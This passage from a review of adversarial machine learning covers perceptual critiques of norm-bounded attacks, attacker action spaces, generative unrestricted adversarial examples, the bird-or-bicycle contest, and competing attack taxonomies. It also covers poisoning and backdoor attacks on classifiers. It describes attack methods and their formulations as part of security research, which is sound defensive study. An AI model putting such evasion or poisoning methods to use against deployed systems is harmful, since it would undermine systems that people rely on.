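The result for digits is the most convincing. A researcher edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels, about 35 out of 784. The saliency-map attack had changed slightly more, 4.90%, without affecting how people read the digits. People saw a different digit in the hand-edited images and rated their certainty at 4.19 out of 5, so a network that gave the new label would have been right.

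The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. People who saw the misleading images rated their certainty at only about 3, so many of the images were probably confusing rather than clear pictures of something else. The limits were also generous. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 0.031, and even ordinary adversarial examples caused noticeably more mistakes at that size. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter acknowledge that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people. The experiment therefore shows that limits need to be checked with people for each dataset, but it doesn't establish whether the usual CIFAR-10 limit is too high.

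A limit that is too high also harms the defence, because adversarial training would teach the network to label an edited digit a 3 when people see an 8.

Replacing the norm with a better measure has proved difficult. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, equals 1 for identical images. It was only 0.36 for the tilted horse, but 0.95 for two portraits in which the researchers had swapped the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of when a difference becomes noticeable. None matched well, including SSIM and distances inside a neural network, though the rarely used L3 norm came closest.

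*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is more favourable to learned measures. It tested LPIPS, which compares how a trained network responds to two images, on several kinds of attack, including distortions and colour changes, and found that LPIPS distance correlated well with how easily people noticed the change. But Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that such a measure depends on a trained network, and researchers want the measure in order to test how reliable such networks are.

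### What a real attacker would do

Gilmer and colleagues' main objection is that better measures of similarity would not help if attackers have no need to keep the image similar. They wrote that well over fifty recent defence papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it by at most epsilon. Many of those papers described their work as a contribution to security, but hardly any described a system that someone would attack this way.

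Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by what they can submit, which they called the action space, and looked for a realistic example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Someone illegally streams a boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
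| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem real to a person | People banned from a building disguise themselves from its cameras while guards watch for odd behaviour |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer writes any message that delivers the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

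Attackers often don't need their changes to be invisible. In the boxing example, the people watching the illegal stream are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer has even more freedom, because there is no original message to stay close to. Malware only has to keep working, so its author can choose among all the programs that do the same damage.

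Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which the attacker needs the change to be undetectable. A less noticeable attack may work for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. They described their examples as sketches and accepted that a realistic case might appear. Their conclusion therefore depends on their not having found such a case, but the papers they criticised had offered little evidence against it.

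The usual motivating examples were weak because the attackers in them had easier or more effective options. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind knocks signs over too, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, and a spray that makes the plate unreadable would work better. At a guarded checkpoint, a mask that fools both the guard and the camera would work better than glasses that fool only the camera.

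Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignored the norm bound. They used Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. One attack by Gilmer's group left every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit unchanged and altered the background freely. The digits remained readable, but the network misclassified all of them. A simpler attack, which didn't use the network's parameters, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error after six attempts.

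A larger norm budget would not fix this. The altered digits were so far from the originals that a limit wide enough to include them would also include images of other digits. Training a network to give the same label to everything within that limit would make no sense.

### Errors without any perturbation

An attacker may not have to alter an image at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, more than twice the 4.8% misclassified by the same design with ordinary training.

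Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He wrote in the paper that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method leads directly to an error in most undefended networks, although the errors it finds are a tiny share of all possible images. He recommended choosing a model according to how often it is likely to face an attacker.

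Mądry and colleagues' figures show how this works. Suppose a share p of all inputs comes from an attacker who keeps within the L-infinity limit, and that the ordinary network gets all of those wrong. The two networks are equally accurate when

(1 − p) × 95.2% = (1 − p) × 87.3% + p × 45.8%

This gives p ≈ 15%, so the defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about one input in seven is an attack of this kind. The threshold would be lower if errors under attack did more harm than other errors, as they might in a security system. But the calculation also assumes that the attacker stays within the norm bound, which Gilmer and colleagues dispute.

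### Making adversarial examples from nothing

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, removed the original image from the definition. If o(x) is the label that people give to an image x and f(x) is the network's label, an unrestricted adversarial example is any recognisable image for which

o(x) ≠ f(x)

The usual adversarial example is a special case in which x must also lie within epsilon of a correctly classified image. The broader definition excludes fooling images, because people don't recognise anything in them.

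The difficulty is finding images that people still recognise. Song and colleagues used a generator g(z, y), a network that turns a label y and a list of random numbers z into a new image. To make a picture that people see as y but the target network labels t, the attack goes as follows:

1. Train the generator on labelled images, together with a second classifier c that checks whether its pictures show the right class.
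2. Pick a random starting point z⁰.
3. Search for a nearby z that minimises the loss below.
4. Show the picture to five people online, and count it as a success only if most of them choose y.

loss = −log f(t | g(z, y)) − λ₂·log c(y | g(z, y)) + λ₁·d(z, z⁰)

Here f(t | ·) and c(y | ·) are the probabilities the two classifiers give to the labels t and y. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the picture recognisable as y. The last penalises moving z far from its starting point, because otherwise the search might produce the same picture every time. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

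Song and colleagues tested five defended networks. Three used adversarial training, and two had certified defences, which prove for many images that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the label. The table compares the results with those for small perturbations.

| Defence | Dataset | Small perturbations | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
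| Certified, Kolter and Wong | MNIST | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial training | SVHN (house numbers) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | CelebA (faces, labelled male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns measure different things. The figures for small perturbations give the share of existing images that an attack can make the network misclassify. For the certified defences, every generated image already fooled the network, and the figure is the share that people recognised as the intended digit. This share shows that many such images exist, but not how likely the network is to receive one. Song and colleagues point out that the proofs remain valid because they cover only small perturbations.

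The generated images were also imperfect imitations. When people saw one beside a real MNIST digit, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time in the test against Raghunathan and colleagues' network. They picked out perturbed images 92.9% of the time when the perturbations were large enough to fool that network about as often. The generated images also transferred poorly. A network with the same design as Mądry and colleagues' but ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly, so most exploited weaknesses specific to one trained network.

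### The bird-or-bicycle contest

If an attacker may use any recognisable image, nobody can look up its correct label in a dataset. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a contest with an easy question and human judges. A defender would submit a model that labels images "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attacker would see the model's code and parameters and could submit any image, including a new photograph or a 3D rendering, and one confident mistake by the model would break the defence.

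The organisers tried to make the correct answer unambiguous. At least three people would check each submitted image, and all had to be certain that it contained one of the two objects and not the other. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, give a bird riding a bicycle as an image they would reject. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it had to be real or look real, so a cartoon bird did not count. A defender who disagreed with the judges could appeal to a review board.

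A model could abstain on any image from an attacker, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so it couldn't abstain on everything. The organisers would open a defence to attack and offer a small prize for breaking it. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the total prize money. These rules favour the defender, because a model that recognises an image as strange can abstain without working out what it shows. But a defence had to resist every attack, so one that resisted 99.9% of them would still lose.

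The contest was to start after a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small L-infinity changes, small L2 changes found by the Boundary Attack, and rotations and shifts. The table shows some results from the contest's GitHub repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Models could abstain on 20% of the images, and the table gives their accuracy on the rest.

| Model | Ordinary images | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity attack | Boundary Attack |
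|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Baseline trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry met the condition for starting the contest, but the contest apparently never took place. The repository still describes the organisers as verifying the entry and "preparing to launch" the full version. According to Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, the repository was last changed on 17 September 2020.

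So the perfect score is weak evidence of robustness to unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had shown that a defense could easily beat two of the three warm-up attacks without making a model more robust. Their example added random noise to the image and rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1. The noise disrupted the Boundary Attack, and the rounding hid the small differences in output that the L-infinity attack needed. They had planned the full contest because a fixed list of attacks encourages such tricks.

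### The case for small norms

The fate of the contest supports the argument that norm limits make testing practical. If a change is small enough, the image keeps its original label, so a researcher can test thousands of images automatically without anyone checking them. The contest, by contrast, needed several judges for every image, an appeals procedure and a limit of ten attacks per team per day.

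A small enough budget answers part of the perceptual objection, because a norm doesn't have to match human vision if everything within the budget looks the same. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter's edited digits show that researchers have to check this, particularly for L0. But even a well-chosen budget doesn't cover changes such as rotating a picture of a dog.

Small-norm robustness can also be defended as a minimum requirement. Every small perturbation that leaves the correct label unchanged is also an unrestricted adversarial example, so a network that fails the easier test also fails the harder one. This argument gives good reason to distrust a network that fails but little reason to trust one that passes, as the lines drawn across MNIST digits showed. It also doesn't justify using a defence that makes more mistakes on ordinary images if the likely attacker would knock over the sign instead.

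The weakest part of the case for small norms is the expectation that progress on them would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant small-norm attacks as a toy problem that was easy to score, and had expected its solution to be useful elsewhere. Their paper, which Goodfellow co-authored, reported that in practice the best defences trained directly on the norm being tested, and that the benefits did not extend to other kinds of attack.

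The strongest argument for norm bounds is that small perturbations remain a precise way to study what networks learn, which is the question Szegedy and colleagues began with. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this use and suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Goodfellow added that basic research of this kind may later help with security too. This argument doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' objection, because it drops the claim about attackers that they objected to.

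Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this division. Norm-bounded attacks have continued to help explain how networks work, as in Gorton and Lewis's experiments on superposition and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's measurements of how many dimensions a class occupies. These attacks look less reliable as a guide to security. In the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, robustness under L-infinity did not even carry over to L1.

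There is less recent evidence about physical attacks. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises against face recognition in real-life conditions and compared the results with earlier computing research. They concluded that digital perturbations work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition. That agrees with Gilmer and colleagues, although one study of face recognition can't show whether the same is true of other systems.

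## Surveys that reorganised the field, 2016–2018

Gilmer and colleagues' list of action spaces was one of several attempts to organise a fast-growing literature. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman complained that the work was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no common vocabulary. They tried to supply one in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, which they revised for publication in 2018 as *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. At least four other surveys appeared by the end of 2018, and each divided the field differently.

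### From the sensor to the action

Papernot and colleagues started with the whole system around a model. In a self-driving car, a camera photographs a traffic sign, software turns the photograph into numbers, the model turns the numbers into class probabilities, and the car brakes or drives on. An attacker can interfere at any stage, by altering the sign, the image file, the model or its output.

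The survey then separates attacks during training from attacks at inference, when the trained model is in use. During training, the weakest attacker can only read some of the data. Stronger ones can add examples, change existing ones or tamper with the learning algorithm, which the survey calls "logic corruption". At inference, attackers differ mainly in how much they know about the model.

Papernot and colleagues classified attackers' goals using the standard trio of computer security (confidentiality, integrity and availability) and added privacy. An attacker breaches confidentiality by copying a valuable model, and privacy by finding out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. An integrity attack makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses, and an availability attack makes its outputs unreliable or stops people from getting them. Papernot and colleagues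 acknowledged that integrity and availability attacks often use the same methods, and that availability means little for a model on its own. For example, an image that makes a self-driving car stop causes a wrong output from the model and a denial of service for the car's owner.

Barreno and colleagues had distinguished integrity from availability mainly by the type of error, and the change can confuse readers who use both schemes. Papernot and colleagues give false positives in face recognition as an example of an integrity attack, because a positive there is a match and the error lets an impostor in. Barreno and colleagues used "positive" to mean an alarm, so they would have called the same event a false negative.

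### A table of attacks and gaps

The centre of the survey is a table of published attacks at inference. Its rows answer three questions about the attacker:

- Does the attacker know the inside of the model?
- Can the attacker handle the model's inputs and outputs directly, or only reach it through the pipeline, for example through a camera?
- Does the attacker have the training data?

The columns give the attacker's goal. Two cover integrity, one for any wrong output and one for a wrong output the attacker chooses. The other three cover membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data), extracting training data and extracting the model.

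The printed eyeglass frames of Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues are classed as white-box and "through pipeline only", because the attacker knew the face recognition model but had to reach it through a camera. They appear in both integrity columns because the wearer could either avoid recognition or pass as someone else. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's printed photographs appear in both the white-box and black-box halves of the table because they also fooled the phone app. Few other schemes of the period separated the attacker's knowledge from the attacker's physical access.

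Empty cells in the survey's table indicate attacks that nobody had yet published. The 2016 version lists no black-box attack that made a model output a label chosen by the attacker, and the survey concluded that forcing a chosen label was harder without access to the model's internals. The 2018 version lists two, Szegedy and colleagues' original work and the ensemble attack by Liu, Chen and colleagues.

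Most of the entries concern integrity (17 of 22 in 2016 and 22 of 30 in 2018, counting a paper once for each cell it appears in). No column covers availability.

Poisoning has its own section outside the table, with results that the literature on images rarely mentioned. One is a limit that Kearns and Li proved for an attacker who controls a share β of the training data. To keep the error rate at ε, any learning algorithm needs

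β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the attacker may control at most about 9% of the data. This limit assumes the worst case, and a less skilled attacker needs far more. Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40% of the training labels at random to degrade a support vector machine, or about 30% when they started with examples that the model classified with confidence.

The table also conflicts with the survey's definitions. Papernot and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with "some information about the model or its original training data", but they list as black-box several attackers who have the training data.

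### What the 2018 version dropped and added

The 2016 version ended with a theorem. It treats every attack as a change in the distribution of the data, so that poisoning changes the distribution used for training and evasion changes the one the model meets afterwards. Suppose that the best available classifier has an expected loss of L on ordinary data. An attack is "α-effective" if even the best classifier for the attacked data has an expected loss of L + α. If an attacker is present with probability q and always uses an attack that is at least α₀-effective, then every classifier of that kind has

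expected loss ≥ L + q·α₀

With L = 0.02, α₀ = 0.10 and an attacker present 20% of the time, the loss is at least 0.04. The survey called this a "no free lunch" result. The result follows almost directly from the definition, and Papernot and colleagues left open the harder question of when such attacks exist. A second theorem showed that a richer class of models can reduce the loss, although in practice richer models also need more data.

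The 2018 version dropped both theorems, along with the learning theory and game theory around them. It instead discusses trust among the people who own the data, build the system, use it or can otherwise influence it. Which goal is at stake depends on who distrusts whom. A company that distrusts its customers wants to keep its model confidential, while patients who distrust a model's owner want to keep their data from that owner.

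The 2016 version used only the term "source-target misclassification", but the 2018 revision also noted that other papers called this "targeted" and called simple misclassification "untargeted". That October, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) used yet another arrangement, based on Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for designing secure computer systems.

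### Extending the older scheme to deep networks

Biggio and Roli started with the attacker instead of the system. They kept the four parts of the 2014 attacker model (goal, knowledge, capability and strategy) and made each general enough for deep networks. The goal combines a security violation (integrity, availability or privacy) with attack specificity and error specificity. Capability covers whether the attacker can change the training data and what changes the application permits.

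They wrote the attacker's knowledge as a list of four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only an estimate of it or a substitute for it.

| Attacker | Knowledge | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Nothing |
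| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The exact training data and parameters |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The kind of algorithm as well |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Exact knowledge of any component |

The notation makes it easy to see how attackers differ, but it has no symbol for queries. An attacker who labels the stand-in data by querying the target therefore gets the same entry as one who labels it by hand.

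The strategy is a single optimisation problem. If D_c is the attacker's original set of samples, Φ(D_c) is the set of permitted alterations and A measures how well an attack works, the attacker looks for

D_c* ∈ argmax A(D_c′, θ) over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

For evasion, A can be the model's confidence in a wrong class. For a poisoning attack that aims to cause as many errors as possible, A is the loss on clean validation data after the model has trained on the altered samples:

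maximise L(D_val, w*) subject to w* ∈ argmin ℒ(D_tr ∪ D_c′, w)

Here D_tr is the clean training data and ℒ is the function that training minimises. The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, because changing the poisoned samples also changes the parameters w* that the model learns. Gradient-based poisoning therefore needs much more computation than evasion, and the usual method of simplifying the inner problem was impractical for deep networks.

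Biggio and Roli devoted a full section to poisoning attacks and another to defences against them. They classified backdoors as poisoning attacks on integrity. A backdoor makes a network misclassify only inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen, such as a mark on a stop sign. They gave privacy attacks only a few lines and a list of references.

### Lists of named attacks

Akhtar and Mian took a more practical approach in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. They wrote a glossary, described each attack under its own name, and summarised twelve attacks in a table. The table lists the attacker's access to the model, whether the attack has a target label, whether the perturbation is universal, the perturbation's norm, and whether the method takes one step or many. In a final column, they rate each attack's strength in asterisks, based on their impression of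 the literature. The survey has no section on attacks during training.

In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) sorted attacks under three headings. "Threat model" covers the type of error, the attacker's knowledge, the target label and the number of optimisation steps. "Perturbation" covers whether one perturbation serves all images, whether its size is a goal or a limit, and how the researchers measured it. "Benchmark" covers the dataset and the network. Only some of these criteria describe the attacker, since the number of steps describes the algorithm and the benchmark describes the experiment.

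Yuan and colleagues excluded poisoning for lack of space, and set aside confidentiality and privacy to concentrate on attacks that reduce a model's performance. They described Barreno and colleagues' three axes and then adapted them, but these exclusions left little of the original scheme. They dropped influence, because every attack in the survey happens after training, and reduced the security violation to a choice between false positives and false negatives. They kept the term specificity but used it in its newer sense, the choice of label, without pointing out the change.

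The axis for false positives and false negatives did not suit images either. Yuan and colleagues called a fooling image a false positive, because the network detects an object where people see none, and an ordinary adversarial image a false negative, because the network fails to recognise an object that people can. In their table, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's paper on fooling images is the only false positive, and all the other attacks are false negatives. The axis did at least give fooling images their own category, which the split into targeted and untargeted attacks did not.

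The surveys also disagree about well-known attacks:

| Attack | Akhtar and Mian | Yuan and colleagues | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, goal | Targeted | Untargeted | Untargeted in its basic form |
| Fast gradient sign, size | L-infinity | Element-wise, with no limit | L-infinity, at most ε |
| L-BFGS, size | L-infinity | L2 | L2 |
| L-BFGS, steps | One | Many | Many |
| Saliency map, size | L0 | L2 | L0 |

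Some of these are probably slips. For example, Akhtar and Mian's own formula for the L-BFGS attack minimises the L2 norm. The entry for the fast gradient sign method's goal has a different cause. The method has both targeted and untargeted versions, so a table with one row per named attack has to choose one or list both, a problem that a scheme for classifying attackers does not have.

Chakraborty and colleagues took the pipeline and most of the training-time capabilities from Papernot and colleagues' survey, and covered a wider range of attacks than either list. They gave attacks that extract information about a model a section of their own and discussed evasion and poisoning together in another. They also divided black-box attackers into three kinds:

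- A non-adaptive attacker can draw on the same distribution as the training data and trains a local model on it.
- An adaptive attacker chooses inputs, sees the target's labels and trains a local model on the results.
- A strict attacker can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs.

These match the three weakest levels of the 2015 taxonomy by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues but have new names. Chakraborty and colleagues also kept its comparisons with chosen-plaintext and known-plaintext attacks in cryptography.

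### One attack in five schemes

To show how the surveys differ, the table applies each one's definitions to the same attack. The attack targeted MetaMind's hosted digit classifier, using the fast gradient sign method on a substitute model trained with labels the target returned.

| Survey | Classification | What the scheme leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Inference, integrity, any wrong output, black-box without training data | Size of the change, number of queries |
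| Biggio and Roli | Evasion, indiscriminate, error-generic, gray-box or black-box | Whether the attacker can query, and how often |
| Akhtar and Mian | Black-box, untargeted, image-specific, L-infinity, one step | What the model returns, number of queries |
| Yuan and colleagues | False negative, black-box, untargeted, one step, separate perturbation for each image | Whether the model returns labels or scores, number of queries |
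| Chakraborty and colleagues | Evasion, adaptive black-box | Size of the change, number of queries |

All five agree that the attacker does not interfere with the target's training and does not have its parameters. They agree much less about what to call this attacker's knowledge. Biggio and Roli cite the substitute attack under both gray-box and black-box attackers. By their notation it should be gray-box, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, so X needs no hat. Akhtar and Mian call an attack black-box if the attacker lacks the parameters, but they mention a rival convention in which using any information about the target makes the attack "semi-black-box". The target's labels would count as such information.

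"Adaptive" is more likely to mislead. Chakraborty and colleagues use it for an attacker who chooses queries and learns from the answers, while researchers working on defences use it for an attacker who knows about the defence. An attacker who trains a substitute without knowing that the target has a defence is therefore adaptive in the first sense, but would be called oblivious in research on defences.

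"Exploratory" has three meanings in these surveys. Papernot and colleagues use it for any attack at inference, whether it causes errors or collects information. Biggio and Roli treat it as another name for evasion. Chakraborty and colleagues reserve it for probing a model to learn about it, and list evasion separately. Under their definition, only the querying in the attack on MetaMind would be exploratory.

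The number of steps is also a misleading guide to the number of queries. Yuan and colleagues associate one-step attacks with few queries and iterative attacks with many. The substitute attack takes one gradient step per image, but training the substitute first takes thousands of queries. Papernot and colleagues called the number of queries a key measure for comparing black-box attacks but did not include it in their table.

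The attacker also has two goals, first to build a rough copy of the model and then to use the copy to cause errors. Papernot and colleagues' table lists only the second goal, which is reasonable because the copy is not exact and the attacker has no other use for it. But a company that sells access to its model might worry more about the copying.

### How far the surveys unified the vocabulary

The surveys agreed more on how to categorise attacks than on how to define the terms. By 2018, all five classified attacks as white-box or black-box, and nearly all also classified them by whether the attacker wanted a particular label. But a white-box attacker has "some information" in Papernot and colleagues' survey and complete knowledge in the other four. Akhtar and Mian's glossary defines "threat model" as the types of attack a paper considers, such as black-box attacks, while Papernot and colleagues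 used the term to mean the attacker's goals and capabilities.

A researcher comparing two results therefore still had to read both papers' assumptions. Biggio and Roli's scheme was the most precise about the attacker's knowledge, and the only one of the five that distinguished the two meanings of "targeted".

NIST's 2025 taxonomy settles some of these disagreements. It reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for one with minimal knowledge, and calls everything in between "gray-box". Papernot and colleagues' definition implied that an attacker who has only the training data is white-box, but NIST's definition excludes that attacker. NIST also groups model extraction with privacy attacks, as Papernot and colleagues did in their table, although their text treats it as a breach of confidentiality.

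The older meaning of "targeted" is still used in one part of NIST's taxonomy. There, a targeted poisoning attack changes the model's output on a few particular samples, which is close to how Barreno and colleagues used the word in 2006.

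## The move to deep learning conferences and the concerns that lost attention

The older vocabulary came from security research, while the newer one came only partly from deep learning conferences. The table shows where twelve of the main papers appeared. Many first circulated as preprints, so some dates in the table are later than those given so far.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
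| 2006 | Barreno and colleagues, three axes | ASIA CCS | Security |
| 2011 | Huang and colleagues, revised taxonomy | AISec | Security |
| 2012 | *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* | ICML | Machine learning |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues, gradient attack on PDF detectors | ECML PKDD | Machine learning |
| 2014 | Szegedy and colleagues, first adversarial images | ICLR | Deep learning |
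| 2015 | Goodfellow and colleagues, fast gradient sign method | ICLR | Deep learning |
| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues, goals and saliency-map attack | IEEE EuroS&P | Security |
| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues, defensive distillation | IEEE S&P | Security |
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner, three attacks | IEEE S&P | Security |
| 2017 | Papernot and colleagues, substitute models | ASIA CCS | Security |
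| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues, projected gradient descent | ICLR | Deep learning |
| 2018 | Athalye and colleagues, obfuscated gradients | ICML | Machine learning |

Machine learning conferences had covered attacks well before 2014. NIPS held a workshop on adversarial environments in 2007, and ICML, another leading conference, published the poisoning attack on support vector machines in 2012. ICLR, a newer conference, then published three of the most influential papers on image classifiers.

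Security venues also published research on adversarial examples in deep networks. IEEE S&P, one of the main security conferences, published defensive distillation in 2016 and, in 2017, the attacks that broke it. The work on printed eyeglass frames appeared at CCS, another main security conference. The tenth AISec, a workshop on AI and security, was held in 2017 and included ZOO and Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors.

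Security conferences continued to publish research on adversarial machine learning, but mostly on deep learning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness to evasion, selected 77 papers, 64 of them from machine learning venues. The share may be different for the field as a whole, because the survey covers a narrow topic.

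The literature grew quickly. Biggio and Roli counted 150 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over two years. Carlini (2018) published a reading list for newcomers, which by its last update in November 2019 linked to a full list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) put the number of papers from the previous six years at more than 2,300. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, Carlini's full list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025. A continuation by Waseda University added 2,806 in the following year.

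These totals are not strictly comparable. Anderson counted adversarial machine learning in general, while the Waseda list relies on a classifier trained on Carlini's entries and includes attacks on chatbots that have little to do with perturbed images. A crawl for *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) found just over 10,000 papers potentially related to adversarial examples, about one in 60 of those searched. Of the 10,000, 1,652 seemed to be about defences.

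### The charge of rediscovery

Biggio and Roli complained that many of the new papers treated 2014 as the start of the field. They dated it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could evade a linear filter. They also accused deep learning researchers of rediscovering techniques that security researchers already knew, including surrogate models and iterative gradient attacks. They added that adversarial training was not very different from a defence that Dalvi and colleagues had proposed in 2004.

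Biggio and Roli had a stake in the matter, since they had co-written some of the overlooked work. But Gilmer and colleagues agreed that research on defences against small perturbations had mostly developed without close links to the earlier literature. Their co-author Goodfellow had also co-written the first two papers on adversarial images. The earlier work was not completely unknown, though, since the 2015 taxonomy by Papernot and colleagues pointed out that attackers were already evading classifiers that did not use deep learning.

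The deep-network papers contributed more to some ideas than to others, and they added a great deal to the idea of surrogates. Biggio and Roli describe their own 2013 attack on PDF detectors as evidence of transfer "at least in a gray-box setting", between models trained with the same algorithm on different data. Szegedy and colleagues showed transfer between different network designs, and Papernot and colleagues attacked hosted models of unknown type.

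Deep learning research mainly made retraining on attacks faster. Dalvi and colleagues had already proposed simulating the attack, retraining the classifier and repeating the process. The fast gradient sign method made this fast enough to do at every training step of a deep network. Biggio and Roli considered both versions heuristic, with no formal guarantee that the process would converge or produce a robust model.

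Projected gradient descent is a more complicated case. The attack itself was close to the one from 2013, and the idea of training against the worst allowed perturbation was older still. In 2009, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had shown that for linear support vector machines, such training can amount to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. The penalty comes from the effect of the worst perturbation on a linear score. If the label y is +1 or −1 and no input value may change by more than ε, then

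min y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 3, −1 and 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, the attacker can lower the score for the correct label by 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45. Goodfellow and colleagues' εmn is the same quantity, written as an average weight times the number of pixels.

A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues had to approximate the worst perturbation by running the attack. They provided evidence that the approximation was good enough to train on, and they produced an MNIST network that withstood attacks within its stated limit for years. The older theory gave no reason to expect either result.

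The charge of rediscovery is therefore fair about ideas and credit, but it understates the results. The earlier work also had not shown that leading image classifiers would fail on changes too small to see, a discovery that Biggio and Roli, too, call surprising.

Later accounts have partly corrected the date given for the
start of the subject. Carlini put the 2013 attack on PDF detectors among the preliminary papers on his reading list. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls the paper by Szegedy and colleagues seminal but acknowledges that the subject began with work on spam. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes the narrower claim that the study of adversarial examples against neural networks began with Szegedy and colleagues. Even that is disputable, because the PDF experiments had included neural networks, although much smaller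 ones.

### Poisoning

The 2015 taxonomy by Papernot and colleagues is the clearest sign that the field had narrowed. They declared any tampering with training "outside the scope" of their paper. That limit was reasonable for a single paper, but later papers borrowed the taxonomy's terms for attackers' goals and knowledge, and those terms did not cover an attacker who changes the training data.

Researchers were also late to study poisoning in deep networks. Kearns and Li had studied learning from maliciously altered data in 1988, and security researchers had poisoned spam filters and traffic monitors by 2010. Biggio and Roli cite work from 2017 as the first to poison the training data of deep networks, and call it preliminary. The delay was partly due to the amount of computation these attacks require.

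These concerns lost attention even though real cases existed. Biggio and Roli give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

Poisoning lost attention relative to evasion, but the amount of research on it grew. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reviewed more than 80 papers, found that research on poisoning began in the mid-2000s and became widespread in the late 2010s. The surveys of poisoning it cites appeared after 2018.

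### Availability and false alarms

Papernot and colleagues dropped availability from their 2015 taxonomy. They wrote that the integrity of the classification was "of paramount importance", and all four of the attacker goals they list concern a wrong or less certain answer. The taxonomy has no category for an attacker who wants the owner to switch the system off. Their later survey included availability again, but not in its table of attacks.

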